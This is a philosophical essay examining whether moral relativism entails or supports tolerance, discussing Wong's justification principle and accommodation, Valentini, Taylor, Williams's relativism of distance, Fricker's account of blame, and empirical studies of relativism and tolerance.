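Bennigson's argument needs a moral principle because agent relativism, as he uses it, does not specify when C should interfere. But some philosophers think relativism is a moral theory in its own right. In *How Relativism Got Meta*, Sepielli puts it in the same category as utilitarianism and credits the idea to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Both are theories of what makes acts right or wrong. A utilitarian thinks an act's rightness depends on how much well-being it produces, and a relativist thinks it depends on what some person or society believes.

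Philosophy Now's *Moral Relativism and Cultural Chauvinism* also describes relativism as a normative theory, on the grounds that relativists will tell someone who condemns another culture's practices that he *ought not* to regard that culture's members as answerable to him. Many people who call themselves relativists do say this, but an appraiser relativist need not.

Lew Godwin objects to Sepielli's classification. He argues that utilitarians tell people what counts as a reason for action, whereas relativists describe what rightness is and leave particular moral standards to determine which acts are right. Sepielli replies in *More on Relativism*. He accepts that saying what rightness depends on differs from saying what property rightness is, but he thinks utilitarians and relativists can each make either kind of claim. A utilitarian could say that rightness is the property of maximizing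 well-being, and a relativist could say that people ought to do what their society approves of without saying what property rightness is.

Sepielli seems to be right that there is a moral theory of this kind, whether or not it should be called "relativism". Harman's relativism about what moral judgments mean is a different theory, and Sepielli's argument does not commit people who hold it to a rule about following their society's code. Harman doubted that such a rule was clearly a version of relativism, because it could be a moral principle that applies to everyone.

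Anyone who does accept the rule avoids one of Williams's objections. If "everyone ought to follow their own society's code" is true for everyone, its supporters already believe in one nonrelative moral truth, and they can add a duty of tolerance without new inconsistency. But they cannot derive that duty from the rule. Under the rule, B ought to invade, and if A's code requires its people to fight back, both sides ought to go to war. The rule also doesn't require people to let others follow it, just as a goalkeeper doesn't have to let in a shot that the striker was right to take.

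Kagan adds that people who care about tolerance have reason to reject the rule that each person should obey the code of their own society. He imagines someone who wholeheartedly condemns slavery, as her society does, and asks why she would want to tell people in a slaveholding society to go along with theirs. He raises this against relativists who think moral claims are really commands, but it should also trouble anyone who recommends the rule because it sounds tolerant, since the rule tells people to obey their society's code even when that code supports slavery.

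Sepielli offers a possible explanation for why people forget this. College students meet classmates with many different values, often lack the skill to persuade them, and want to be liked. They learn not to present themselves as moral experts, and this norm becomes so familiar that they hardly notice it is a moral one. Relativism then looks like a neutral description of how discussion works. Sepielli admits that he is speculating, but he cites a study by James Beebe and David Sackris in which acceptance of moral objectivism was lowest among people in their late teens and early twenties. If he is right, some people see tolerance as part of relativism because they were already committed to tolerance when they became relativists.

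A supporter of the rule might amend it to say that nobody may stop other people from following their society's code. This is closer to a duty of tolerance, but when two codes conflict, it can forbid both an invasion and the defense against it. B's soldiers would violate the amended rule by stopping A's people from living as A's code permits, and A's army would violate it by stopping B's soldiers from following B's code. The rule can protect A only if it doesn't require others to respect B's commitment to invading.

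Laura Valentini defends a principle with an exception of this sort. Nieswandt explains in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?* that Valentini thinks we have a duty to obey local social norms, though other considerations can outweigh it. Nieswandt gives the example of an atheist who dresses modestly in a religious building. Valentini derives the duty to obey norms from a more basic duty to respect people's authentic commitments, as long as those commitments are morally permissible and respecting them is not too burdensome. If it is impermissible to invade a country to suppress polygamy, no one has this basic duty to respect B's commitment to doing so. But B's own code permits and even requires the invasion, so Valentini's principle protects A only if some standard other than B's code determines what is permissible.

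## The repair that adds a principle of justification

Bennigson's argument depends on whether people in other societies are acting wrongly. The philosopher David Wong started from a different question, which was what we would have to be able to tell those people before interfering with them. In *Moral Relativity* (1984), he proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Wong called this the justification principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the principle covers more cases if relativism is true. The argument goes roughly as follows:

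1. We should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them, supposing that they were rational and knew the relevant facts.
2. If relativism is true, some people have moral values that differ from ours, and neither logic nor facts would give them a reason to accept ours.
3. If our case for interfering with these people relies on values they don't share, we could not justify the interference to them.
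4. So in those cases we should not interfere.

The principle can permit interference that a person objects to at the time. If a skater is heading toward thin ice, we may grab her arm even if she protests, because she would accept our reason if she knew about the ice. But "rational" cannot just mean "inclined to agree with us", or the principle would permit any interference.

Wong's argument has one clear advantage over Bennigson's. On Bennigson's argument, we leave foreigners alone because they are doing nothing wrong, so there may be nothing to tolerate. An appraiser relativist who accepts the justification principle can still think a foreign practice is wrong. If she could stop it but holds back because she couldn't justify stopping it to the people involved, she is tolerating it in the full sense.

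### A society that restricts its press

The encyclopedia's example is about freedom of the press. Suppose the claim that individuals have a right to free speech is true in a liberal society but false in another society, which restricts its press for the good of the community. The liberal society is considering sanctions to make the other repeal its press laws.

An objectivist in the liberal society may believe that everyone has a right to free speech and that any rational, informed censor would come to see this. So she can think the sanctions are justifiable to the censor even though he disagrees now. A relativist has to admit that her case for sanctions relies on values that have authority in her society but not in the censor's. If both accept the justification principle, only the relativist has to oppose the sanctions.

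The example is more convincing if the censor has a respectable reason. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), Wong argues that there is a case for restricting speech that seriously threatens the shared understandings on which mutual trust depends. Speech that stirs up hatred can also silence its victims by making them afraid to identify themselves as members of the targeted group. Wong mentions that many European countries forbid Holocaust denial. A society that cared more about trust and less about liberty might forbid much more, and its censors might not be making any factual mistake that outsiders could correct.

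Many real censors are less respectable. Suppose a government bans reports of a cholera outbreak to prevent panic, and people die because they don't know which wells are infected. Outsiders could justify interfering by appealing only to the facts and the government's own concern for the community. Wong's argument therefore protects only restrictions that their supporters would still defend if better informed.

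It also matters who is owed the justification. Sanctions put pressure on officials, so the principle requires the liberal society to be able to justify the sanctions to them. But the press laws interfere with journalists, and a jailed editor may reject the values her government invokes. If her government accepts the principle, it owes her a justification too. If it does not, outsiders who apply the principle strictly have to leave her in jail because they could not persuade her jailers.

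The same problem arises with slavery. A slaveholder might be rational and well informed and still see no reason to free anyone, but few people would conclude that others must let him keep his slaves. A more plausible version of the principle would allow serious harm to victims to outweigh it. The argument would then support a presumption against interfering, and its strength would depend on how much the victims matter in the interfering society's morality.

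Wong applied his argument to abortion in the same chapter, and Philip Devine criticized him in *Relativism, Abortion, and Tolerance* (1987). The principle is hard to apply to abortion. A law against abortion interferes with women who want one. Some of them would deny that a fetus has a right to life however rational and well informed they were, so the principle seems to count against the law. But someone who believes that a fetus is a person will say that abortion interferes with the fetus, and nobody can justify anything to a fetus. The two sides disagree partly about whether a fetus is owed a justification. So neither can offer the principle to the other as a neutral way to settle the matter, though each can apply it by its own standard.

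### What relativism adds to the principle

As the encyclopedia's entry points out, the justification principle is already a kind of tolerance principle. Relativism only makes it apply more widely. Suppose a town forbids building on land that floods, and a new survey finds that more land floods than was thought. The survey extends the ban to new plots, but in a town without such a ban, the same survey would not restrict building at all.

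鍾's (2021) master's thesis on Wong, *Rethinking the Relation Between Moral Relativism and Tolerance*, distinguishes two ways relativism might justify tolerance. It might give us a reason not to interfere with something we disapprove of, or it might show that tolerance is a value. Wong's argument gives such a reason only to people who already accept the justification principle, and it doesn't show that tolerance is a value.

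Another objection is that someone who becomes a relativist may lose her reason for accepting the principle. Wong derived it from Immanuel Kant, who rejected relativism because he thought that morality makes the same basic demands on every rational being. Wong thought that a relativist might still have reason to accept the principle, perhaps on grounds unrelated to Kant.

This seems right. People often keep a principle after giving up the theory that led them to it, and many people who have never read Kant think they owe an explanation to anyone they coerce. It is also consistent to require more for interfering with people than for judging them. A police officer may be certain that a house contains stolen goods and still need a warrant to enter. Likewise, a relativist can call the press laws wrong by her own standard and still think she needs a justification the censor could accept before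 she forces him to change them. But without Kant's theory or a replacement for it, she cannot claim that everyone must accept this requirement.

The principle therefore binds only those societies whose morality includes it. If only the liberal society has it, that society must not interfere with the restrictive society's press laws, but the restrictive society may still interfere with foreign broadcasters. Society B, whose code commands it to suppress polygamy everywhere, can ignore the principle. 鍾 also criticizes Wong's principle on the question of whether it is itself universal. If it is valid for everyone, at least one moral principle is not relative, and if it isn't, the argument cannot establish a universal duty.

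Wong seems to accept this limit in his later work. One section of *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* sets out an argument that, according to its heading, is "contingent upon the acceptance of certain values" as well as on relativism. Such an argument can still matter a great deal to people who hold those values, which explains why someone with liberal views might reasonably become more tolerant after accepting relativism, even though B's general would not.

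### Testing the argument by deleting relativism

Wong's argument may not need relativism even to widen the principle's reach, because irresolvable disagreement might widen it just as far. An objectivist might think that everyone has a right to free speech but that some rational, informed people will never recognize it, perhaps because they would have needed a different upbringing. She cannot persuade those people that sanctions are justified any more than a relativist can. If she accepts the justification principle, she too has to oppose the sanctions, even though she thinks the censors are mistaken about something true for everyone.

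Wong himself accepts that a disagreement can persist even when one answer is correct, because people may lack the evidence to settle it or may interpret the evidence through very different frameworks. He doubts that this explains all important moral disagreements, but the objectivist needs it to explain only the dispute about the press.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what it means to justify something *to* someone. It could mean giving people reasons they would accept if they were rational and informed. Then the objectivist's argument works as well as the relativist's, and relativism is unnecessary. Or it could mean giving people reasons that apply to them whether or not they would accept those reasons. Then relativism makes a difference, because the objectivist thinks the right to free speech gives the censor a reason to stop and the relativist thinks it does not.

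But under the second meaning, the principle protects much less well against zealots. A crusader who wants to stamp out false religion believes his reasons apply to everybody. If he is right, he satisfies the principle, even if no rational unbeliever could ever be persuaded. The first meaning would restrain him, but it would do so without relativism.

This suggests a general test for arguments from relativism to tolerance, which is to remove relativism from the premises and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, relativism was unnecessary. If it doesn't, relativism contributes something, and removing the other premises one at a time will show what else the conclusion depends on. The table applies this test to Bennigson's argument and to both versions of Wong's.

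| Argument for tolerance | Without relativism | Without its moral principle |
|---|---|---|
| Bennigson: interfere only with people who are acting wrongly | Fails | Fails |
| Wong: interfere only for reasons that apply to the other side | Fails | Fails |
| Wong: interfere only for reasons the other side would accept, given irresolvable disagreement | Still works | Fails |

None of the arguments works without its moral principle, so none shows that relativism by itself entails tolerance. The test shows which premises a conclusion follows from, but not why anyone accepts them. For example, someone may believe that the dispute about the press is irresolvable *because* she is a relativist, and she might stop believing it if she gave up relativism.

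Some arguments reach tolerance only by replacing relativism with another theory. Pomona College's *Moral relativism and tolerance* (2009), a set of notes for a philosophy class, considers the premise that a society may interfere with others on the basis of its moral code only if that code is correct. Relativists think each society's code is correct for that society, so if this kind of correctness is enough, the premise rules out no such interference.

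If a code has to be correct for *everyone*, relativists must say that no code qualifies, and then no society may interfere on moral grounds. But as the notes point out, the view that no code is correct is moral nihilism, and accepting it means giving up relativism. Nihilism is also a poor basis for tolerance. It would remove B's moral reasons for invading A, but B might want to invade for A's oil, and a nihilist could not call that wrong.

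### Accommodation

Wong later defended a different kind of relativism, along with a value that he thinks every adequate morality must include. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argued that there is more than one true morality but that human nature limits which moralities can be true. This view, which he calls pluralistic relativism, does not imply that a morality is true just because some society accepts it.

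The view is partly meant to explain what Wong calls moral ambivalence. We feel it when we disagree with someone about morality but can see that their position is reasonable, and become less confident that ours is uniquely right. Wong gives an example from his childhood in a Chinese American family in the Midwest. His mother told him that she did not understand the American obsession with happiness, because she thought fulfilling one's responsibilities to others mattered most. He partly agreed with her, but he also wanted to be free to pursue happiness. He thinks that people in such conflicts often hold the same values but rank them differently.

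Christopher Gowans's 2007 review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains how Wong limits the range of true moralities. Morality's function is to promote social cooperation and individual flourishing among creatures who are often selfish. Wong infers that any adequate morality will include some norm of returning good for good, since people can't rely on pure altruism. But many moralities can meet such requirements, and they may rank values such as individual rights and community differently.

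Wong thinks that accommodation belongs among the universal requirements. Sullivan, in *Moral Relativism and Chinese Philosophy*, quotes his description of it as a commitment to "supporting noncoercive and constructive relations with others" whose ethical beliefs conflict with one's own. The reasoning seems to be this:

1. An adequate morality has to promote social cooperation.
2. People who need to cooperate will inevitably have some serious moral disagreements.
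3. If they stopped cooperating, or tried to coerce each other, whenever they disagreed, their morality would not be doing its job.
4. So an adequate morality has to value noncoercive and constructive relations with people who disagree.

This argument works without relativism, because none of its steps requires more than one true morality. An objectivist who thinks a single morality is true can agree that people will keep disagreeing about it and that they need to cooperate anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that this is not strictly an argument from relativism. Wong's theory has a relativist part, which allows several true moralities, and a universal part, which limits them. Accommodation comes from the universal part.

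鍾 suggests that Wong's later view might still connect relativism and tolerance, because accommodation, a value related to tolerance, could be part of pluralistic relativism itself. That is true in a sense, but it doesn't support the original inference. A theory that requires accommodation trivially entails it, but the claim that moral judgments are true only relative to a standard does not, and many other relativists accept that claim without Wong's limits.

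If every adequate morality values accommodation and B's code gives it no place, then B's code is not a true morality even for B. The universal part of Wong's account allows him to draw this conclusion, which the earlier repairs could not support. He can still think that moral judgments are relative, because he limits the standards that they can be relative to.

But B might accept that accommodation is a value and still rank it below suppressing polygamy. Wong thinks that true moralities can differ in this way, by giving different priorities to values they share. To rule out B's ranking, he would have to show that the universal requirements determine both that accommodation matters and how much it matters. So a universal value of accommodation does not automatically give every society a duty to leave others alone.

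It is also doubtful whether the need for cooperation extends to foreigners. B's people might cooperate well with one another, partly because they share an enemy. Wong's argument is strongest when the people who disagree have to live together, or when two societies depend on each other for trade or water. It is weaker for two societies that could ignore each other, and weakest for a strong society that can take what it wants from a weak one.

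Critics may also question Wong's account of human nature. Gowans mentions Mahayana Buddhists, who believe that everyone can completely overcome self-interest and become a bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings. Wong's case for a norm of reciprocity assumes that self-interest is harder to overcome than that. His case for accommodation does not depend directly on this assumption, and someone with no self-interest could still value accommodation. But if people can dispute the facts about human nature, they can dispute which requirements are universal.

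### More than letting others be

Accommodation asks for more than tolerance in some respects. A government can tolerate a religious minority by leaving its members alone and never speaking to them. According to Gowans, Wong thinks people should also try, where possible, to learn from those they disagree with, compromise with them, and settle differences in ways that preserve relationships. Gowans sees these recommendations as an attempt to recover what is true in the "often-derided" claim that relativism provides a basis for tolerance.

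In other respects, accommodation requires less, because it is one value among others and a person can take it seriously and still oppose a practice. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong argues that the practical side of relativism "cannot be a simple matter of letting others be", and he applies accommodation to female genital cutting and abortion. These are good tests because people on both sides often live in the same country, where doctors, schools and courts have to adopt some policy.

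Wong begins his discussion of genital cutting by asking what the practice is. This matters because the term covers procedures from a small nick to the removal and stitching of much of the external genitals, and an argument that is convincing about one may fail for another. He calls it "cutting" rather than "mutilation", which avoids condemning every form in advance.

Wong cites works from several sides, including an essay by the anthropologist Fuambai Ahmadu, who writes about the practice as both an insider and an outsider. Richard Shweder raises doubts about the prosecution of women from the Dawoodi Bohra, a Muslim community, and Brian Earp replies with an argument against legalizing the "circumcision" of underage girls. Lynn Thomas's history of a 1956 ban in Meru, Kenya, has a title that means "I will circumcise myself", a phrase associated with girls who defied the ban. Someone who wants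 to end the practice has reason to study that episode, because it suggests that coercion can make people more attached to what it forbids.

Wong also cites a newspaper report about Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, where doctors in 1996 considered making a small ritual cut for girls from Somali families. The girls might otherwise have had a more severe procedure elsewhere. The hospital dropped the idea after protests. The proposal illustrates how accommodation differs from tolerance, because the doctors were looking for something that both sides could accept and that might have spared some girls a worse injury, rather than leaving the families alone.

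The obvious objection is that the two sides would have been compromising over someone else's body. A girl too young to consent is not a party to the moral disagreement in the way that her parents and doctors are, and a good relationship between those adults does not justify harming her. Accommodation can explain why the doctors should talk to the parents and take their reasons seriously. Whether the doctors should make the cut also depends on how much harm it would do and what adults may decide for a child, and people who value accommodation equally may disagree about those questions.

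Wong's 1984 argument about abortion concerned whether one side could justify interference to the other. In 2023, he also considers how the two sides see each other. He follows the section on abortion with sections on "undermining stereotypes of the other side" and "fostering pluralistic encounters". He cites, among other works, an interview study of how Americans understand abortion and a paper by Sarah Cowan and colleagues on why people help others despite conflicting values. Someone may drive a friend to the clinic while still thinking abortion is wrong, and in doing so she does more than leave her friend alone.

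Wong also cites several works on Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, in which randomly selected citizens studied and discussed abortion before a national referendum. Voters then removed the constitutional ban. An assembly like this can help people understand their opponents and may produce a decision that more of them regard as fair. But the country still had to choose a law. People who believe abortion kills a person now live under a law that permits it, just as people who believe women have a right to abortion had lived under one that did not. Accommodation gives more guidance on how a society should make such a decision than on what it should decide.

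It can also point to aims on which opponents might cooperate. People on both sides of the debate over legal abortion may want fewer unwanted pregnancies and more help for poor mothers. Neither side would have to change its mind about abortion to work on these aims, and each might afterward find it harder to think of the other as fanatics.

### Humility and learning from others

In *Cosmopolitanism's Uneasy Relationship with Pluralism*, Wong (2025) considers how people can respect the diversity of values across cultures and still see themselves as members of one human community. Many philosophers have relied on John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moralities might all endorse the same principles, each for their own reasons. Wong argues that this strategy does not do enough to address concrete conflicts, and he proposes a "toolkit" of values in place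 of a universal moral ideal.

One of the tools is accommodation, which Wong now calls a "meta-value" because it applies when people disagree about their other values. He says that Confucianism inspired it. From accommodation and the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Daoist text, he derives another value, humility. A humble person in this sense wants to learn how other people's cultures, life histories and choices led them to see things as they do. This may help her get along with them better, but she does not begin by trying to decide who is right.

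The toolkit idea seems more modest than Wong's claim that every adequate morality includes accommodation. The two are compatible, since every society might need a value that one tradition expresses especially well. But adopting a value because it suits a particular problem does not show that everyone else must adopt it. To show that, Wong still needs his earlier argument about what moralities are for.

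The Pomona notes suggest a difficulty for any relativist who wants to learn from other cultures. If I think it is safe over the hill and you can see lions there, I should change my mind, because there is a fact you are better placed to know. The notes argue that it is easier to see why other cultures' opinions matter if there are moral facts of this kind. If each society's standards apply only to that society, it is hard to see what one society could learn from another.

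This is a good objection to a rigid relativism, but a weaker one to Wong's. He thinks different moralities share many values but rank them differently, so one society may understand a shared value better than another does. An American who values independence above all might learn from a family like Wong's how much people gain from obligations to their parents. She could then give those obligations more weight without deciding that her own morality had been false.

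## Weaker links between relativism and tolerance

Wong can call B's code inadequate only because part of his later theory is not relativist. Relativists who don't want to add a universal part could make a weaker claim. Perhaps relativism lets people keep the tolerance they already value, gives them a reason not to judge very remote ways of life, or makes them more tolerant in practice. Someone might instead keep the universal duty and give up a little relativism, by treating tolerance as the one moral truth that holds for everyone.

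### Tolerance as a local value

If the people of A value tolerance and then become relativists, they do not have to stop valuing it. By A's standard, it is still true that people ought to be tolerant, and A's people can go on teaching this to their children, writing it into law and criticizing one another for bigotry.

Some people would still feel less sure of a value once they learned that it was local. *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (Fricker, 2010) quotes a late essay in which Williams describes a "queasy liberal", who loses confidence in liberalism after learning that it is a recent idea. This liberal assumes that a correct morality must apply to everyone who ever lived, so if liberalism were correct, everyone in the past who was not a liberal would have been bad or stupid. The liberal finds this a foolish thing to think and decides that liberalism cannot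 be correct. Williams thought the liberal should give up the assumption and keep the liberalism. Someone who learns that tolerance is a local value can likewise give up the assumption and go on valuing tolerance.

Relativism does undermine some commitments to tolerance, though. If A's people are tolerant because they believe God gave every human being a right to be left alone, they will need another reason to be tolerant once they stop believing in rights that hold for everyone.

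It is less clear what A's people can demand of B. The philosopher Kenneth Taylor, in Philosophy Talk's *How to be a Relativist*, distinguishes being bound by a norm from being entitled to hold someone to it. Holding someone to a norm means criticizing her for violating it, and sometimes punishing or coercing her. On his view, a norm binds a person only if she would endorse it after a certain kind of ideal reflection. He sees no guarantee that everyone would endorse the same norms, and thinks even what counts as ideal reflection can vary between cultures, so a norm may bind one person and not another.

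Taylor then distinguishes tolerant from intolerant relativists. Tolerant relativists think people can never entitle themselves to hold someone to a norm that does not bind her. Intolerant relativists, including Taylor, think they sometimes can. On this view, if I endorse a ban on slavery as a norm for all rational beings, I entitle myself to hold you to it, even if you would endorse slavery after ideal reflection and so are not bound by the ban. You may likewise entitle yourself to resist me. Taylor thinks this explains why moral norms seem universal and why moral conflicts can be so serious, although the norms are relative.

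The labels can mislead, because an intolerant relativist may hold other people to a norm of tolerance. Suppose A's people endorse tolerance as a norm for everyone. If they are intolerant relativists, they can hold B to it and condemn B's plans to invade, but if they are tolerant relativists, they cannot, because the norm does not bind B. People who want to defend tolerance abroad therefore have a reason to prefer intolerant relativism. But if B's general is also an intolerant relativist and endorses a ban on polygamy as a norm for everyone, he is entitled, in the same sense, to hold A to the ban.

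In an essay also called *How to be a relativist*, Taylor concedes that many of the standard arguments against relativism work against the tolerant kind. One difficulty is that B's people might, even after ideal reflection, reject the tolerant relativists' claim that nobody can entitle himself to hold others to norms that do not bind them. If tolerant relativists reply that the claim is true whatever B's people would endorse, they need to explain why this limit on entitlements is not relative when other norms are. They might say that the limit is only a fact about what entitlements are, but then it may not amount to a duty, since someone can lack an entitlement to do something without being forbidden to do it.

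One practical advantage of treating tolerance as a local value is that the people of society A can decide its limits. A norm that no society should interfere with another would forbid A to help a neighbor that society B had invaded. A's people may prefer a norm that protects only peaceful practices, and they can adopt it without asking what relativism permits. But this advantage doesn't depend on relativism, since objectivists could adopt the same norm.

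### Tolerance as the only exception

Someone who wants tolerance to bind everyone could say that it is the only objective moral truth and that all others are relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this possibility but warns that its supporters would have to show that it is more than an ad hoc maneuver. An exception is ad hoc if people make it only to escape an objection. For example, if a man says that all politicians lie, then exempts the one he voted for when somebody mentions her, his exception is ad hoc unless he has an independent reason, such as her record, to think she is honest.

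This proposal does establish a universal duty. If tolerance is an objective moral truth, B's general is wrong to invade, regardless of his moral code. The proposal is also consistent, because its supporters no longer say that *all* moral judgments are relative. But they have to explain why the judgment about tolerance is an exception.

The usual argument for relativism starts from moral disagreements that nobody can rationally resolve, which makes it difficult to exempt tolerance from relativism. A and B may disagree in this way about both polygamy and tolerance. If the first disagreement is a reason to think there is no single truth about polygamy, the second seems to be an equally good reason to think there is no single truth about tolerance.

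A supporter might reply that tolerance is a special kind of norm because it regulates conflicts between moralities, just as the rules of soccer apply to both teams without determining either team's tactics. But the teams have agreed to play soccer, whereas B has not agreed to be tolerant, and B's code already requires it to stop other societies from permitting polygamy.

To show that the exception is not ad hoc, supporters would need grounds for tolerance that do not depend on wanting the exception, and they would have to explain why similar grounds do not establish other moral truths. Human nature is an obvious candidate, but philosophers who appeal to it usually find several universal values. The encyclopedia's entry describes Martha Nussbaum's view that all human beings share some experiences, such as bodily appetites, and that each has a corresponding virtue. Its examples of these virtues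 are courage, moderation, justice and generosity. Williams doubted that human nature could settle much about ethics, but he expected any ethical life to include some restraints on killing, injury and lying. Facts about human beings seem to support such restraints at least as well as they support tolerance.

It would also be strange for tolerance to be the only objective moral truth. Suppose that sailors from A board a slave ship from a society that permits slavery, and free the captives. If everyone has an objective duty not to interfere with other societies, the sailors have acted objectively wrongly, while the slave traders have acted wrongly only relative to some moral codes. Few people who value tolerance would accept that freeing slaves is objectively wrong but selling them is not.

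A supporter could avoid this result by saying that the duty of tolerance does not cover practices that badly harm unwilling people. If that limit also holds for everyone, there is an objective truth about which harms are bad enough to justify interfering, and the duty of tolerance is no longer the only objective moral truth. A supporter could also say that the slave traders themselves violate the duty by interfering with their captives. Then the duty would protect individuals as well as societies, and it would presumably condemn murder, theft and forced marriage everywhere, which would leave much less of morality relative.

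### The relativism of distance

Williams looked for something true in relativism without deriving a duty from it. *The Truth in Relativism* (1975) introduced the view he later called the relativism of distance, and he developed it in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. He thought relativists and their opponents both divide the world too simply into "us" and "them". Relativists think a group's moral judgments apply only to that group, while their opponents think those judgments apply to everybody. Williams thought other groups are at varying distances from us, and that distance affects whether it makes sense to judge them.

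He measured this distance by asking whether people could adopt another group's outlook. An outlook is a *real option* for a group if its members already have it or could come to live by it in their actual historical circumstances without losing their hold on reality or engaging in extensive self-deception. Two outlooks are in *real confrontation* if both are real options for some group. They are in *notional confrontation* if some people know about both, but at least one is not a real option for them.

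Williams gives the outlook of a medieval samurai as one example of an outlook that is no longer a real option. Enthusiasts today could act out parts of a samurai's life, such as learning to fight with swords and swearing loyalty to a leader, but they could not live it, because they would still be citizens of a modern state with jobs and police. Williams thought that trying to make a whole industrial society live this way would require an enormous illusion.

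According to the relativism of distance, words such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" apply to another group's outlook only in real confrontations. In notional confrontations, such appraisal is inappropriate, so Williams would not say that the samurai's outlook was wrong, or that it was right for the samurai. In the essay about the queasy liberal, he explained that under standard relativism people should make certain judgments, whereas under his version there are certain judgments they need not make.

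In subjects other than ethics, we can criticize an outlook even if we could no longer adopt it. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. No chemist could seriously believe this now, but we can still say that the theory is false. Williams thought ethics was different because ethical disagreements are not about an independent reality in the way that scientific ones are. In his 1975 paper, he argued that appraisal has a point because of its connection with our own concerns, and that notional confrontations lack this connection.

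This suspension of judgment applies to a society's outlook as a whole. We can still call a particular samurai brave or cruel, although Williams warned that we often misunderstand people when we consider them apart from the practices they lived by. He also thought justice might be an exception. We can describe a whole society as unjust without asking who was to blame, and our own ideas of justice have roots in earlier ones. So it may make sense to ask whether a medieval hierarchy was unjust, even though nobody could return to it now.

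The relativism of distance is not a limited form of tolerance, because tolerance requires both disapproval and the power to interfere. Someone who follows Williams suspends disapproval of a medieval samurai's outlook, for example, and has no power to interfere with a person who died centuries ago.

Questions of tolerance arise between living societies, and Williams thought that all confrontations between cultures today are real. Societies now have to deal with one another, and he wrote that once two groups have met, "there is a new 'we' to be negotiated." On his theory, members of each group can therefore judge the other's outlook and disapprove of it, but the theory does not cover whether they may act on that disapproval.

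Williams recognized that some surviving traditional societies have outlooks that outsiders could not adopt. He thought they raise the different question of whether the rest of the world can or should use its power to preserve them, "like endangered species". Declining to judge such a society would not answer this question. Suppose a government is considering a road through the territory of an isolated people. Officials who make no judgment about that people's morality still have to decide, by their own values, whether to build it.

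Fricker argues that Williams's test excludes more moral judgments than he intended. He meant to exclude judgments about remote outlooks, such as the samurai's, but allow judgments about contemporary cultures and more recent ancestors. Fricker doubts that a group of Western liberals could authentically adopt the moral outlook of a Yemeni village, and calls the attempt "Reality TV minus the TV". Nor could people today live as the Victorians did, denying women the vote and feeling ashamed of bare ankles. If it is appropriate to judge only outlooks that people could adopt, then judging some living cultures and nearly all past ones seems inappropriate.

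Williams's definition may allow a reply about the village. A confrontation is real if both outlooks are real options for *some* group, and Williams noted that options can be one-sided. Members of traditional societies can often take up a version of modern life, even when people in modern societies cannot take up theirs. So if the villagers could become liberals, the confrontation is real, even though the liberals could not become villagers. This reply helps less with the Victorians, who are no longer alive to adopt another outlook.

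More fundamentally, Fricker objects that it is unclear why the possibility of conversion should matter. Williams let outsiders condemn human sacrifice in a society they actually meet, and Fricker asks why we cannot condemn sacrifices that took place long ago in the same way. She also considers the exception for justice ad hoc, because many of our other moral concepts also descend from earlier ones. Fricker seems right. If we understand an old practice well enough to know that it involved killing captives, our inability to adopt it does not make it harder to judge.

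Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams with a new interpretation of "outlooks". The word is somewhat open to interpretation because Williams applied his relativism to fairly large systems of belief, not to single practices. Perhaps we share enough of the Victorians' outlook to judge them, even though we could not share their views about women. But a successful defense would not link the theory more closely to tolerance. According to Gray, distance relativists say nothing about societies too remote to assess, but think that contemporary societies can appropriately assess one another.

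Fricker suspects that *blame* is what seems out of place across great distances. In her view, we should not blame people for an act if their historical or cultural position kept them from seeing what was wrong with it. She imagines a schoolmaster who regularly caned boys a few decades ago, when most people considered this a proper part of school discipline. We can judge that he was assaulting children without blaming him, though we might feel a kind of disappointment that he did not see further than most people of his time. A teacher who caned boys today, when everyone around him could see the problem, would be to blame.

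This applies to living societies as well, since culture can limit what people see just as history can. It gives outsiders a reason to be less harsh toward people who grew up with a practice the outsiders condemn, but it does not require them to leave the practice alone. For example, a parent could have taken away the schoolmaster's cane without blaming him for using it.

### Whether believing relativism makes people tolerant

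Some relativists look for a psychological link between relativism and tolerance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jesse Prinz claimed in 2007 that accepting relativism makes people more tolerant, even though relativism does not give them a reason to be. Westermarck had made a similar but more cautious prediction 75 years earlier.

Something can cause tolerance without justifying it. A good night's sleep may make a judge more lenient without giving her any reason to think the defendant deserves a lighter sentence. Similarly, becoming relativists might make people less eager to interfere with others, even though relativism does not imply that they shouldn't. Such an effect would be worth knowing about, but we can find out whether it exists only by studying people.

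Tilley complained in 1994 that the claim was "armchair psychology" without thorough research behind it. He added that it would make relativism more attractive than its rivals only if the tolerance were genuine, rather than apathy or complacency, and no plausible nonrelativist view could have the same effect. He thought the second condition was unlikely to hold, because some nonrelativist views, such as the Golden Rule, prescribe tolerance.

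Someone who has stopped caring what happens in other countries will not want to invade them, but this is apathy, not tolerance. She may be just as indifferent when her own government starts persecuting a minority. *Toleration and prejudice‐reduction*, a psychology paper, describes tolerance as having limits, which people reach when their reasons for rejecting a practice outweigh their reasons for accepting it. Researchers could therefore try to distinguish tolerance from apathy by asking people about practices such as honor killing as well as about unfamiliar customs. Tolerant people should object at some point, but apathetic people may never do so.

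Psychologists have since done some of the research that Tilley found lacking. In *Relativism or tolerance?*, Collier-Spruel, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) developed separate questionnaires for moral relativism and moral tolerance. They gave them online to nine samples totaling more than 3,200 people, along with measures of 40 other characteristics. The participants were on average in their late thirties, and 83 percent were white. Relativism and tolerance overlapped but were distinguishable. People who scored higher on tolerance tended to care more about a broad range of moral values, while those who scored higher on relativism tended to care less about moral values and to act on them less.

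These results suggest that tolerance, as the researchers measured it, is not apathy, since apathetic people presumably would not care more about morality than others do. But the results also give some support to Tilley's worry about relativism, since relativists may sometimes leave others alone because less is at stake for them. The study cannot settle this because it measures how traits correlate across many people, not why any one person holds back.

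Two of the researchers, Lauren Collier-Spruel and Mike Furr, described the results for general readers in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Tolerant people tended to score higher on relativism, and it was very common to be both tolerant and relativist. Relativism may make some people more tolerant, but 71 percent of the people who scored low on relativism also scored high on tolerance.

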